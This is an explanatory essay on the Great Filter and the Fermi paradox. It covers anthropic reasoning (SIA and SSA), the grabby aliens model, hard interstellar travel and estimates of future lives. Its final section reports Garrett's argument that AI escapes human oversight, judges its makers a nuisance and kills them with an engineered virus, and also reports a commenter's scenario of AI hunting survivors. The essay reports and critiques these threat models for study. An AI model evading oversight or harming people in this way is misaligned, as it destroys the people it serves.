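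### Grace's argument that the filter is ahead

In *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*, Grace (2010) applied SIA, SSA and a third rule to the filter, and found that they generally imply a higher risk of extinction than we would otherwise expect. Her simplest example has three planets and three stages of life, with humanity at the middle stage. In each of three possible worlds, one planet reaches the last stage and the filter stops the other two, at a point that differs from world to world.

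| Where the filter is | Planets that reach the first stage | Middle stage | Last stage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first stage | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Between the first and middle stages | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Between the middle and last stages | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |

The three worlds start out equally likely. Under SIA, we weight each by its population, which gives 3:5:7. We are at the middle stage, which contains a third of the population in the first world, a fifth in the second and three-sevenths in the third. Multiplying the weights by these shares gives 1:1:3. The chance that the filter is ahead of us therefore rises from one in three to three in five, because a filter ahead of us leaves more civilisations at our stage.

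The effect is large with realistic numbers. Suppose that pq is 10⁻²² and that p, the chance that a planet produces a civilisation at our stage, could be anything from 10⁻²² to 1, with every power of ten equally likely. If p is above one in ten, almost the whole filter is ahead of us. The chance of that is about 5 per cent before applying SIA and 90 per cent afterwards, because SIA weights each value of p in proportion to its size. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord reached the opposite conclusion by allowing for extremely low values of p, which SIA almost rules out.

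### Should existence count for so much?

Bostrom's story of the presumptuous philosopher is the best-known objection to SIA. Physicists have two equally good theories of the universe, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. The physicists are about to run an experiment to decide between the theories when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because our existence already favours the more populous universe by a trillion to one.

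*On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* has a similar example about life. Alice has spent her whole life in a cell and knows nothing about astronomy. At first, she thinks the chance that life starts on a suitable planet is equally likely to be any power of ten, down to some tiny limit. She then applies a rule proposed by Radford Neal, which usually gives similar results to SIA. It weights each hypothesis by the chance, if that hypothesis is true, that somebody somewhere has exactly her memories. Without seeing outside her cell, Alice becomes 99.9 per cent sure that life starts on more than one suitable planet in a thousand.

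The paper's alternative also takes into account the chance of picking Alice at random from everyone who exists. A larger population makes it more likely that someone like her exists, but less likely that she would be the one picked, and the two effects cancel. The weight of each hypothesis is then proportional to the chance that the universe contains any observers at all:

1 − (1 − p)^N.

With 10²² planets, Alice's existence is strong evidence only against values of p well below 10⁻²². Nearly all of the range that the self-indication assumption (SIA) excludes would remain possible, so the filter could easily be in the past.

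SIA has advantages too. It treats our existence like any other evidence, by favouring the hypotheses that made it more likely, and it avoids some strange conclusions that follow from SSA. But anyone who accepts SIA for these reasons also has to consider simulated people.

Tristan Cook's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (Center on Long-Term Risk) cites Bostrom's estimate that a civilisation with the resources of our supercluster of galaxies could simulate 10²⁹ human lives per second. It would need only about 10⁻¹⁷ of those resources for one second to simulate as many people as will have lived on Earth before we expand. If simulated people can have experiences like ours, SIA favours worlds where civilisations expand and run many simulations. We would then probably be in a simulation, and Grace's argument would no longer show that most real civilisations fail to expand.

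### What SSA implies depends on who counts

Under SSA, the result for Grace's three worlds depends on the reference class. The percentages below count each inhabited planet as one observer.

| Rule and reference class | Filter before the first stage | Between first and middle | Between middle and last |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | 20 per cent | 20 per cent | 60 per cent |
| SSA, all three stages | 35 | 21 | 45 |
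| SSA, first and middle stages | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| SSA, middle and last stages | 29 | 29 | 43 |
| SSA, middle stage only | 33 | 33 | 33 |

If only civilisations at our stage count, being at that stage is no surprise in any of the worlds, and the probabilities stay the same. With the other classes, the probability of a future filter rises, but by less than under SIA. In her post *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future*, Grace concluded that we should expect larger future filters without settling which rule is right. The last row of the table is an exception, and it seems a fairly natural choice for someone asking about civilisations like ours.

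If our reference class includes our descendants, SSA leads to the Doomsday argument. About 50 billion people were born before us, which is a thousand times more likely if 100 billion people will ever live than if 100 trillion will, so humanity probably won't have a long and populous future. Neal, in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, objected that this depends on whom we call human. If our descendants settle the Galaxy only after they put computers in their brains, and we decide such people aren't human, the argument no longer counts against settlement. Neal found it ridiculous that how we define a word could affect what we should expect to happen.

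SIA cancels the ordinary Doomsday argument, just as it restores even odds in room 7. This cancellation works only when we know how many people exist now and are uncertain about the future. In *SIA and the two dimensional doomsday argument*, Grace pointed out that we also don't know how many civilisations are at our stage on other planets. Given that uncertainty, SIA strengthens the case for a future filter.

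### Slow ships or short lives

Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, applied SIA to civilisations that spread from galaxy to galaxy. In their model, civilisations at our stage appear at random, and a fraction q of them expand, all at the same speed v, written as a share of the speed of light. New civilisations can appear only in unoccupied space.

How often civilisations reach our stage is so uncertain that Olson and Ord gave every power of ten the same prior probability, over a very wide range. They then weighted each combination of values by how many civilisations would find themselves, as we do, in unoccupied space 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang. After averaging over the unknown rate, the weight is proportional to

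1 ÷ (q × v³).

The speed is cubed because an expanding civilisation fills a sphere. At half the speed, each civilisation takes up an eighth of the space, which leaves room for eight times as many. If you initially think the maximum practical speed is equally likely to be 10 or 90 per cent of light speed, SIA makes the slower speed 729 times as likely as the faster one, which gives it a probability of 99.9 per cent. If you are undecided between a q of one in ten and a q of one in a thousand, SIA gives the lower value a probability of 99 per cent.

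A search of the sky that found nobody would partly reverse this. If the search could detect a fraction f of the expanding civilisations whose light has reached us, the weight given to each speed becomes

1 ÷ (v³ + f × (1 − v³)).

| Share of visible civilisations the search could detect | Chance that 10 per cent of light speed is the limit |
|---|---|
| None | 99.9 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 98.5 |
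| 10 per cent | 88 |
| 50 per cent | 63 |
| All | 50 |

Slowly expanding civilisations would be visible for a long time before they reached us. If civilisations expanded at a tenth of light speed, 99.9 per cent of those whose light could have reached us by now would still be on their way, compared with only 27 per cent at nine-tenths of light speed. An empty sky therefore counts against slow expansion. Olson and Ord left open how many of these civilisations we would have detected with existing observations.

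The same search would not change the estimate of q, because a universe with ten times as many civilisations at our stage, each a tenth as likely to expand, has the same number of expanding civilisations to detect. Only our own successful expansion would return the estimate of q to its original value, and the warning would no longer be useful by then.

A low q could mean that civilisations die out or that they survive but can't travel. Olson and Ord split q into the chance of surviving until the technology exists and the chance of expanding after that. SIA lowers both chances in the same way, so it supports both extinction and the hard travel hypothesis. But it gives extra reason for pessimism about survival only if travel is possible. Someone already certain that nobody can expand at any significant speed has no reason to change their estimate of q, because on that view other civilisations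 could never have expanded enough to leave less room for us.

SIA can greatly change the beliefs of someone who is uncertain about expansion speed. Suppose you are 99 per cent confident that civilisations can expand at a tenth of light speed, and 1 per cent confident that they are limited to a thousandth. SIA would make you 99.99 per cent sure of the lower limit. But a search that could detect just 1 per cent of visible civilisations, and found none, would bring that back down to about 1 per cent. SIA's support for slow travel is therefore fragile, unlike its support for a low q, at least for anyone who accepts SIA.

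Olson and Ord proposed a test. If SIA is right, projects such as Breakthrough Starshot should run into unforeseen difficulties. If high speeds turn out to be practical, their prediction of greater danger to humanity also loses credibility. Starshot has since stalled, but mainly for lack of money, which hardly confirms their prediction.

### Why are we so early?

About 95 per cent of stars last longer than the Sun, some of them 2,000 times longer. If several hard steps lie between dead matter and a civilisation, all of them are far more likely to happen on a planet that stays habitable for longer. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is a million times more likely to produce a civilisation. Most civilisations should therefore appear in the distant future, around small, long-lived stars.

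Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) calculated in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* that more than 99 per cent of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years. Even if planets stayed habitable for at most 10 billion years, six hard steps would put us among the earliest 11 per cent.

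They propose that civilisations have a deadline to arise. Some civilisations, which they call "grabby", expand quickly, visibly change the space they take over, and prevent others like us from arising there. Once grabby civilisations have filled the universe, no empty space is left for newcomers to arise in. Any civilisation that sees an empty sky must therefore have arisen early, as we did.

The model has three parameters.

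| Parameter | What Hanson and colleagues estimated it from | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| How steeply the chance that a grabby civilisation has already appeared in a given region rises with time | the number of hard steps in the history of life | about the 6th power of time, plausibly the 3rd to 12th |
| How often they appear overall | the assumption that our date is typical of the dates when they start | within about a factor of two |
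| How fast they expand | the fact that we see none | more than half the speed of light |

The second estimate assumes only that humanity has some chance of becoming grabby within about ten million years, which makes our date a reasonable guide to when others start.

The third estimate relies on a selection effect. In the model, grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, and most of those we could see would look larger than the full Moon. If we ignore the expansion of the universe, a civilisation that started 100 million light-years away and spread at a tenth of light speed would be visible to us for 900 million years before it reached us. At nine-tenths of light speed, it would be visible for only 11 million years. So if grabby civilisations spread fast, hardly anyone sees them before they arrive, and we should expect an empty sky.

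Hanson and colleagues estimated that there is roughly one grabby civilisation per million galaxies and that each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. They also estimated that we could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. If they are right, the silence would be temporary, and it would be weaker evidence of a filter than it seems, because many expanding civilisations could exist whose light has not reached us.

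### How many quiet civilisations?

The model doesn't determine our own chance of expanding, which depends on the ratio of civilisations that stay quiet to those that become grabby. Hanson and colleagues assumed six hard steps and quiet civilisations that last a million years. They found that the ratio must exceed 10,000 before we should expect even one other civilisation to have ever existed in our Galaxy, and ten million before we should expect one there today.

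If the ratio is that high, few civilisations at our stage ever expand, so hoping to find neighbours conflicts with hoping to expand ourselves. The astronomer Avi Loeb took the figure of 10,000 to mean that our chance of becoming grabby is below one in 10,000. In *Kipping on Grabby Aliens*, Hanson replied that this reading reverses the argument. If nobody else has ever lived in our Galaxy, the ratio is probably below 10,000, and our chances may be good.

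This hopeful reading depends on not using SIA. Hanson and colleagues note that SIA favours higher ratios in proportion to their size, because a higher ratio means more civilisations like ours. Someone who accepts both their model and SIA would still expect a large filter ahead.

### Are we early, or are small stars lifeless?

Kipping doubted that there were any hard steps. He suggested a simpler explanation, that we do not orbit a small red star because such stars have no habitable planets. Their planets may lose their atmospheres or be exposed to violent flares. Hanson answered that many planets are covered by oceans, which might protect life from most of these problems. Nobody knows who is right, and much of the case for a deadline depends on the answer.

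Cook replicated the work of Hanson and colleagues and found that they had implicitly used the self-sampling assumption (SSA), with civilisations that have not yet expanded as the reference class. When he applied the same rule to a wider range of possibilities, he got about an 85 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe. In most of the worlds that this rule favoured, long-lived planets were uninhabitable, so we were not early and no deadline was needed to explain our date. But when Cook assumed that such planets can support advanced life, the rule favoured grabby civilisations.

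He also objected that Hanson and colleagues had changed reference classes. They estimated the number of hard steps by comparing us with civilisations on planets as short-lived as the Earth, then judged us early by comparing us with civilisations on all planets. If we use the wider class throughout and long-lived planets are habitable, our early date suggests that there were few hard steps.

In *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument*, Hanson replied that this holds only if there is no deadline, and his model proposes one. He added that Cook had mostly assumed short-lived planets from the start. When Cook raised the median for the longest habitable lifetime from about 10 to 500 billion years, the chance that we are alone fell to 58 per cent. Hanson's explanation therefore remains possible, but our early date doesn't establish it.

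Under SIA, by contrast, Cook found a chance of less than 0.1 per cent that we are alone. In the world that best fitted the evidence, out of a million random draws, about 2.5 per cent of civilisations like ours become grabby. That is a much smaller future filter than Grace's argument suggests, but Cook had excluded fractions below 1 per cent in advance. About 7,000 grabby civilisations appear in that world in a volume the size of the observable universe, so Npq is about 7,000, although we see nobody. Fast expansion can therefore hide some of the civilisations that the empty sky seemed to rule out, but it accounts for only about four of the filter's 22 powers of ten.

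### If they are slow or hard to see

The model also requires civilisations to travel between galaxies at more than half the speed of light. Loeb objected that this would take unrealistic amounts of energy and shielding. Hanson replied that the travellers might be millions or billions of years ahead of us, and that he had inferred the speed from the empty sky instead of assuming it. But that inference works only if grabby civilisations exist. If travel is too slow, conspicuous civilisations filling the universe can't explain both our early date and the empty sky.

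Kipping complained that no experiment could show the high speed to be wrong. Hanson answered that engineering studies, and eventually our own travels, will show how fast ships can go. Such evidence could rule out the high speed, but not show that anyone else has reached it.

*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) questions the assumption that we would notice an expansion. If machines spread without capturing much starlight, we can infer little from the lack of a visible frontier about whether they are on their way. Hanson and colleagues had allowed for this. If settled space looks only slightly different from unsettled space, we can no longer infer that expansion is fast, and astronomers might find the edges of settled regions as faint arcs across the sky.

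## Whether hard travel removes the warning

The empty sky is a warning only if it is much more likely when civilisations die out than when they survive. If travel between stars is so hard that almost nobody spreads, we should expect an empty sky either way. It would then be very weak evidence about extinction, and we would have to judge our chances of survival from other evidence.

In 1998, Hanson suggested that fast interstellar travel might be "effectively impossible, even for nanotech-based machine intelligence", perhaps because the space between the stars is harsher than we realise. In that case, he wrote, we would have "good chances of surviving" but little prospect of leaving the Solar System at any substantial speed. His view of our chances is a little too hopeful, because if nobody can travel, the silence is evidence of neither danger nor safety.

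Hanson added that a lower maximum travel speed leaves a smaller filter to explain. At a tenth of light speed, an expansion could have reached us only from about a tenth as far away as at nearly light speed, a region with about a thousandth as many stars. That would reduce the filter to be explained by three of its 22 powers of ten. A maximum of a hundredth of light speed would reduce it by six.

This counts only expansions that could have reached us. Settlers travelling at a hundredth of light speed could still fill and rebuild their own galaxy, and we could see the result from far away. Travel would remove most of the filter only if it were so hard that hardly anyone filled even one galaxy. Each civilisation would then affect a single star, and we might notice its engineering only if that star were nearby. Searches for swarms of solar collectors suggest, at best, that fewer than one star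 in 1.7 million has one, so explaining their absence requires a filter of only about six powers of ten.

### Four explanations of the silence

Suppose that, before looking at the sky, someone divides 100 points of probability among four hypotheses. The weights are only an example.

- *Rare life* (30 points): almost no planet produces a civilisation like ours.
- *Near-universal destruction* (5 points): many planets do, and travel is feasible, but almost every civilisation dies before it expands.
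- *Hard travel* (15 points): many planets do, but almost no civilisation can spread, however long it survives.
- *Common expansion* (50 points): many planets do, and many of their civilisations spread visibly.

The silence rules out the last hypothesis and leaves the other three with 50 points between them, so the probability of each doubles. Suppose astronomers then find life on Mars that arose independently, cutting the weight of rare life from 30 points to 3. Rare life keeps some weight because a later step, such as the evolution of complex cells, might still be very improbable.

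| Hypothesis | Before looking | After the silence | After life on Mars | After life on Mars, leaving out hard travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare life | 30 per cent | 60 | 13 | 37.5 |
| Near-universal destruction | 5 | 10 | 22 | 62.5 |
| Hard travel | 15 | 30 | 65 | – |
| Common expansion | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The silence multiplies the probability of destruction by

1 ÷ (1 − probability of common expansion).

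If the empty sky rules out common expansion, someone who initially gave it a 90 per cent probability would have to multiply the probabilities of the remaining explanations, including destruction, by ten. Someone certain that interstellar travel was impossible would have given common expansion no probability, so they would learn nothing about destruction from the silence.

Hard travel matters most once rare life has become less plausible. The silence and Martian microbes are each equally likely under destruction and hard travel, so neither changes the odds between the two explanations. In this example, hard travel remains three times as likely as destruction. Even if fossils of complex animals on Mars ruled out rare life completely, the probability of destruction would rise only to 25 per cent. If hard travel were not a possible explanation, the same fossils would make destruction certain.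 Bostrom's fear of such fossils therefore depends heavily on his confidence that civilisations can travel between stars.

### What the numbers depend on

Nobody has measured any of these weights. The next table shows how the probability of near-universal destruction changes as weight moves between hard travel and common expansion.

| Weight on hard travel | Destruction after the silence | Destruction after life on Mars |
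|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 per cent | 62.5 per cent |
| 1 | 14 | 56 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 38 |
| 15 | 10 | 22 |
| 30 | 8 | 13 |
| 50 | 6 | 9 |

Beckstead thought deeper investigation would probably further support the view that interstellar settlement will eventually be possible. Someone who agreed might give hard travel 5 points, and would then have to take life on Mars considerably more seriously as a warning.

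The example also treats the hypotheses as mutually exclusive, although civilisations that cannot travel may destroy themselves too. Where life is common and travel is feasible, destruction has 5 of the 55 points, or one in eleven. If the same proportion holds where life is rare or travel is hard, the total probability that civilisations like ours nearly always die out starts at 9 per cent. It rises to 18 per cent after we account for the silence and 29 per cent after the discovery on Mars, compared with 66 per cent if we leave out hard travel. The objection still lowers the probability substantially, but the first table understates the total danger.

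It matters less if we might have overlooked an expansion. If common expansion had a one in ten chance of producing a sky that looks empty to us, it would keep 5 points. The probability of destruction would then be 9 per cent after accounting for the silence, and 18 per cent if we also found life on Mars.

Sandberg and colleagues handled hard travel differently, as one of several possible reasons why we would fail to see anyone, however many civilisations there were. If p is the probability that such a reason exists, the chance of seeing nothing is

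p + (1 − p) × (chance of seeing nothing if no such reason exists).

They argued that their main conclusions hold unless p is very large. But the silence itself raises p, by an amount that depends on how likely one thought an empty sky would be if travel were possible. Suppose p starts at 10 per cent. For someone who put that likelihood at 50 per cent, p rises to 18 per cent. For someone who put it at 1 per cent, p rises to 92 per cent. Sandberg and colleagues found the silence to be only very weak evidence that travel is impossible, because in their model life could easily be rare enough to explain it. The silence is stronger evidence for anyone confident that life is common.

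Evidence about travel could help us tell whether destruction or hard travel explains the empty sky. Suppose that, after the discovery on Mars, engineers built a machine that could turn an asteroid into a working factory, and that this cut the weight we give to hard travel tenfold. The probability of destruction would rise from 22 to 53 per cent. But the machine would also improve our own chances of reaching the stars if we survived.

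### Impossible, or just not worth it?

Bostrom wrote that we should be very reluctant to call anything "forever technologically infeasible" unless it conflicts with a hard physical constraint. Nobody has identified such a constraint for machines that travel at a few per cent of light speed (see the section on crossing between two stars). The strong version of the hard travel hypothesis can therefore be true only if there is an obstacle we don't know about.

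One reader defended that version in the comments on *The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard*, a short post on the forum LessWrong. The reader thought it extremely unlikely that anything self-replicating could survive a trip between star systems, and wondered why so few people proposed this explanation. The reader argued that humans show intelligent life can arise and last for a while, but that we have never seen it spread between stars. The reader also pointed out that everything that reproduces on Earth is surrounded by usable materials and energy, whereas a starship would have to rely on its own supplies for a very long time.

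These are reasons to take the hypothesis seriously, but not strong evidence for it. We haven't yet tried to settle another star, so we can learn little from our failure to do so. The reader's other argument, that nearly all our deep-space probes had failed within a few decades, was wrong. Another reader replied that three of the five probes sent to explore the outer Solar System were still working and the other two had stopped communicating because their power sources ran down.

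A weaker version of the argument is that travel is possible but almost never worthwhile. Another comment compares settling the stars to building the Egyptian pyramids. We can build far better than the ancient Egyptians could, yet no ruler in the past century has had a comparable tomb. Perhaps settling the stars is equally unattractive, and no civilisation tries it. Bostrom answered such proposals by saying that "it takes but one match to start a fire". The comparison is also imperfect because a successful settlement, unlike a tomb, can found others.

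Discovering life elsewhere would affect the two versions differently. If travel is impossible (the strong version), the sky stays empty however many civilisations there are, but if it is only unattractive (the weak version), each additional civilisation is another chance for someone to try. Suppose the fraction of civilisations that expand could be anything from 1 down to one in ten billion, with every power of ten equally likely. About 80 per cent of that range predicts an empty sky if there have been 100 civilisations, but only about 30 per cent does if there have been ten million. Finding independent life on Mars would therefore count against both the weak version and rare life, and only the strong version would keep its full weight in the table.

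Another possible weakness is that civilisations confined to their own stars could still send signals. The defender of hard travel on LessWrong answered that if 10,000 civilisations in the Galaxy used radio, each would on average be alone in a cube 900 light-years on a side, containing millions of stars. Searches so far could easily have missed them, so the hypothesis doesn't yet need a second explanation for the missing signals.

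### Short lives and slow ships

Travel doesn't have to be impossible if civilisations also die young. Rahvar and Rouhani (2026), in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, calculated how long civilisations could last if intelligent life were common. They assumed a million Earth-like planets in the Galaxy, each habitable for five billion years, and supposed that every one of them produces a technological civilisation exactly once. If a civilisation lasts L years on average, the number that exist at any time is

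1,000,000 × L ÷ 5,000,000,000 = L ÷ 5,000.

We know of one civilization, our own. Rahvar and Rouhani took the lack of contact to mean that no more than one exists at a time, which limits the average lifetime of a civilization to about 5,000 years.

They estimated that a ship travelling at a tenth of light speed would need about 3,000 years to get from one Earth-like planet to the next, which is more than half of a civilisation's life. They also considered a Galaxy with two civilisations at a time. These would be about 20,000 light-years apart, so each would have to last some 200,000 years for one to reach the other. Civilisations that lasted between 5,000 and 100,000 years could overlap in time and still never find one another.

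Rahvar and Rouhani stress that these figures are upper limits under optimistic assumptions about life, not predictions. If only one suitable planet in a thousand produced a civilisation, the limit of 5,000 years would become five million. The limit also depends on treating silence as proof that nobody else is there. If the Galaxy could contain 10,000 civilisations without our noticing, as the comment about radio suggests, the average lifetime could be up to 50 million years.

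They justify the stricter limit partly by arguing that we should now be receiving signals from any civilisation that broadcast in the past 100,000 years. But if a civilisation 1,000 light-years away stopped broadcasting 50,000 years ago, its last signals passed Earth about 49,000 years ago. We could detect it now only if it was broadcasting 1,000 years ago.

Slow ships and short lives best explain the empty sky if the settlers are living beings who need a planet like the Earth. Self-replicating probes could instead stop at the nearest star and keep spreading after the original civilisation had disappeared.

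Some of the warning also returns if the hard-travel explanation relies on civilisations being short-lived. Suppose that 5 of the 15 points for hard travel belong to scenarios where ships are slow and civilisations die within a few thousand years. After the discovery on Mars, the probability that civilisations usually die young would be 43 per cent instead of 22.

If the risk is constant, an average lifetime of 5,000 years means a chance of about 2 per cent of dying out in any one century. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, found broad agreement that the risk of human extinction over the next hundred years is probably between 1 and 20 per cent. Even if Rahvar and Rouhani's limit were the true average, most of the experts he cited would have no reason to become more pessimistic.

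### Surviving without spreading

People use the word "filter" for whether humanity survives, whether it spreads between stars, and how much it stands to lose, but these are separate questions. Universe Today's *The Great Filter Part 4* counts difficult or boring space travel as a possible Great Filter, which is correct by Hanson's definition. Bostrom wrote that if the filter is ahead of us, we must give up hope of colonising the Galaxy and fear that our adventure will end soon, or at least prematurely. The first conclusion follows from the definition of a future filter, but the second follows only if civilisations fail to spread because they die out, rather than because the stars are too far apart.

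Hanson's original wording was more careful. He wrote that if the improbable step is ahead of us, we should fear for our future, or "at the very least" accept that our potential is much smaller than it seems. But he also gave a single estimate covering both outcomes, a 1 per cent chance that we will neither destroy ourselves soon nor permanently ban colonisation.

In *The Great Filter – Is it just a matter of time?*, Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026) use the astronomer Milan Ćirković's terms to distinguish two kinds of future filter. "Logistic" filters are technical, biological or social limits that make settling the Galaxy unfeasible or much harder than we suppose. "Neocatastrophic" filters destroy civilisations or set them back. Wilman and colleagues conclude that finding many planets with life but none with technology would be evidence of a future filter, but would not necessarily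 mean humanity is doomed in the near term.

A civilisation could even stay at home without losing anything. Hanson imagined that it might be fairly easy to create "baby universes" with unlimited matter and energy, and that doing so might cause an explosion that stopped anyone nearby from leaving for the stars. Nobody knows whether this is possible. If it were, q would be tiny even though these civilisations had a better future than they could have had by settling any galaxy.

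### No refuge around another star

If humanity can never leave the Solar System, it could still protect itself by spreading to other planets, but not to other stars. Suppose three independent settlements each have a 1 per cent chance of dying out in a given century. The chance that all three die out in the same century is one in a million. But if some other danger has a one in 1,000 chance per century of killing all three at once, the total risk is about one in 1,000, and adding more settlements hardly reduces it. Settling another star would help only if that danger could spread across a planetary system but not between stars.

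Hostile AI might still threaten people who had settled on other planets. *Space settlement and the time of perils* replies to the philosopher David Thorstad, who doubts that space settlement would make humanity much safer. The post quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's view that unaligned artificial general intelligence would probably affect every planet if it affected one, but argues that some settlers would deliberately cut off contact with everyone else and so would not receive a dangerous program. A commenter objected that an AI able to wipe out humanity on Earth could send weapons instead, and that a spacecraft needs only about ten years to reach Pluto. Distance within the Solar System therefore seems a weak defence against an enemy that is looking for survivors, though it could help against a pandemic or a nuclear winter.

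Natural dangers threaten a confined civilisation less than those it creates itself. Newberry lists gamma-ray bursts, nearby supernovae and a collapse of the vacuum of space as natural dangers that could affect the whole Solar System. Wilman and colleagues cite an estimate that a catastrophic supernova or gamma-ray burst affects the Earth about once in a billion years. Newberry cites an upper limit of one in ten million per century for the chance of vacuum collapse. The Sun will keep shining much as it does now for another five billion years. A refuge around another star would therefore mainly protect us from dangers of our own making.

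Confinement might also prevent some disasters. JordanStone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, argues that a civilisation spread across many stars would almost inevitably create something able to destroy the whole Galaxy, such as self-replicating machines or vacuum decay, unless it had an extremely effective government. This is plausible because there would be so many settlements. If each of a billion settled systems had a one in a trillion chance per year of starting such a disaster, we should expect one within about a thousand years, whereas a single system would take a trillion years on average. If machines can't cross between stars, they can't destroy a galaxy. But vacuum decay would spread without ships, so other civilisations could still put us at risk even if none of them could leave its home system.

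### How much smaller the future would be

Some arguments for reducing existential risk rely on the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue in *The case for strong longtermism* that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our actions today. They use Newberry's estimates of the possible number of future lives, with and without conscious digital minds.

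| How far humanity spreads | Future lives without digital minds | Future lives with digital minds |
|---|---|---|
| Earth only | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10²⁷ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10³⁶ | 10⁴⁵ |

Without digital minds, if we could never leave the Solar System, the future would be a billion times smaller than if we settled the Galaxy, but still ten trillion times larger than if we stayed on Earth. Newberry's figure for the Solar System assumes that people eventually use all the Sun's light, about two billion times the power that sustains life on Earth, for an average of 2.5 billion years.

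Mere doubt about travel reduces the expected number of lives much less. Someone who thought hard travel 65 per cent likely, as in the example after the discovery on Mars, would still assign a probability of up to 35 per cent to futures in which humanity might settle the Galaxy. If humanity settled it in all those futures, the expected number of lives would fall by only about two-thirds. To reduce the Galaxy's contribution to that of the Solar System, one would have to put the chance that travel is not hard at about one in a billion. Greaves and MacAskill recognised that many people distrust arguments that rely on tiny probabilities of enormous futures, so they repeated their calculations with much smaller numbers. For comparison, they estimated that spending $100 on bednets against malaria saves about 0.025 lives.

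| Use of $100 | Lives gained if the future holds 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ | 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Preventing pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| Making advanced AI safer | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

The first column gives no weight to space settlement or digital minds. In that column, detecting asteroids and preventing pandemics do less good than bednets, even after counting future generations. Work on AI still does far more good than bednets, but that estimate has the weakest support. Greaves and MacAskill assumed at least a 0.1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe within a century, and that a billion dollars could prevent one in a hundred such catastrophes. They acknowledged that there is no hard quantitative evidence for the value of this work.

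If humanity settled the Solar System but could go no further, it could still have about 10²⁷ future lives, more than in any column of the table. Greaves and MacAskill's argument would therefore largely hold even if travel between stars were hard. By their comparison, the case for asteroid detection and pandemic prevention would fail only if humanity also stayed on Earth and never created digital minds.

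## The claim that AI is the Great Filter

Bostrom's best candidate for a filter ahead of us was a technology that virtually every advanced civilisation discovers and that almost always leads to disaster. Several authors have suggested that AI is this technology. The astronomer Michael Garrett argued in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024) that AI destroys most technical civilisations within about 200 years, before they can settle a second planet.

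### A race between two technologies

Garrett assumed that other technical civilisations arise in the Milky Way and develop AI early in their history and superintelligence (AI far more capable than its makers) soon afterwards. The danger comes in two stages. In the first, rival groups turn AI into weapons. It makes decisions so quickly that a conflict could escalate far beyond what anyone intended, perhaps into a nuclear war that destroys both people and machines. In the second, superintelligence develops too fast for anyone to oversee. It may no longer need its makers, may find them a nuisance because they use energy and space, and could kill them with an engineered virus. Garrett doubted that linking brains to computers would protect us, because an AI would gain little from a partner that thinks slowly, ages and needs constant upkeep.

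Settling several planets would reduce the danger. If AI destroyed one settlement, the others could learn from the disaster, and people could test advanced AI in an isolated outpost first. But AI depends mainly on computing power and data, while settlers need energy, strong materials and a way to stay healthy in space. Garrett thought superintelligence might be only a few decades away, but that a self-sustaining settlement on another planet could take many decades or centuries. He expected other civilisations to face the same gap and develop superintelligence while they still live on only one planet.

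| Step | Support that Garrett gives |
|---|---|
| Other technical civilisations arise in the Galaxy | assumed |
| They develop AI, then superintelligence | assumed |
| AI advances faster than space settlement | argued from our own experience |
| The same happens everywhere else | assumed, with the Earth as the only example |
| AI can destroy its makers | argued, through war or an engineered virus |
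| It nearly always does | assumed, because civilisations will probably misjudge its effects |
| The machines disappear too | argued only for war, otherwise inferred from the empty sky |

Even on Earth, the two technologies are not really separate. Garrett expected AI to be a key tool for settling other planets, so a civilisation that slowed down AI might also delay its own escape. According to *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, SpaceX unveiled a satellite in June 2026 designed to serve as an orbital AI data centre, and it hopes to launch up to a million. If such plans succeed, AI will have an industry in space before people have a self-sustaining settlement there. A reader of Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024), which discusses Garrett's paper, objected that superintelligent machines would reach any space colony before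 its settlers did, since they can withstand much greater acceleration. If so, a second planet would be a poor refuge from the danger in Garrett's second stage, though it might still help people survive a nuclear war on the first.

### What a 200-year lifetime does in the Drake equation

Garrett estimated that the first three factors in the Drake equation, which concern stars and planets, multiply to about 0.1 per year. For the chances of life, intelligence and technology he used a combined value of another 0.1. He called this highly optimistic and noted that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude smaller. On these figures, a new civilisation appears in the Galaxy every hundred years, so

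number of civilisations at any one time = 0.01 × L.

If technical civilisations last 100 to 200 years on average, the Galaxy contains only one or two at a time. Most radio telescopes observe a tiny part of the sky, so they would almost certainly miss another civilisation. Garrett suggested that astronomers may need instruments that can observe nearly the whole sky at once.

A lifetime of 200 years is therefore consistent with the failed searches, but so are much longer ones. If civilisations lasted a million years, 10,000 would exist at a time, and we could easily have missed them all. The result also depends on the optimistic value for life, intelligence and technology. If those three factors multiplied to one in a billion, the Galaxy would produce one civilisation every ten billion years, and we could not infer from the silence how long civilisations last.

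Because L is an average, a few long-lived civilisations can raise it greatly. Suppose that of every 10,000 civilisations, 9,999 die after 200 years and one lasts a billion years. The average lifetime is then about 100,000 years, and the Galaxy contains about 1,000 civilisations at a time instead of two. Even one such survivor in a million would raise the number from two to 12.

As in Crawford's example, short lifetimes do less to explain why nobody has settled the Galaxy. If one new civilisation arose every hundred years, there would be 100 million in ten billion years, and AI would have to stop practically all of them. If the 100,000 galaxies that astronomers have searched for waste heat produced civilisations at the same rate, the total would be ten trillion.

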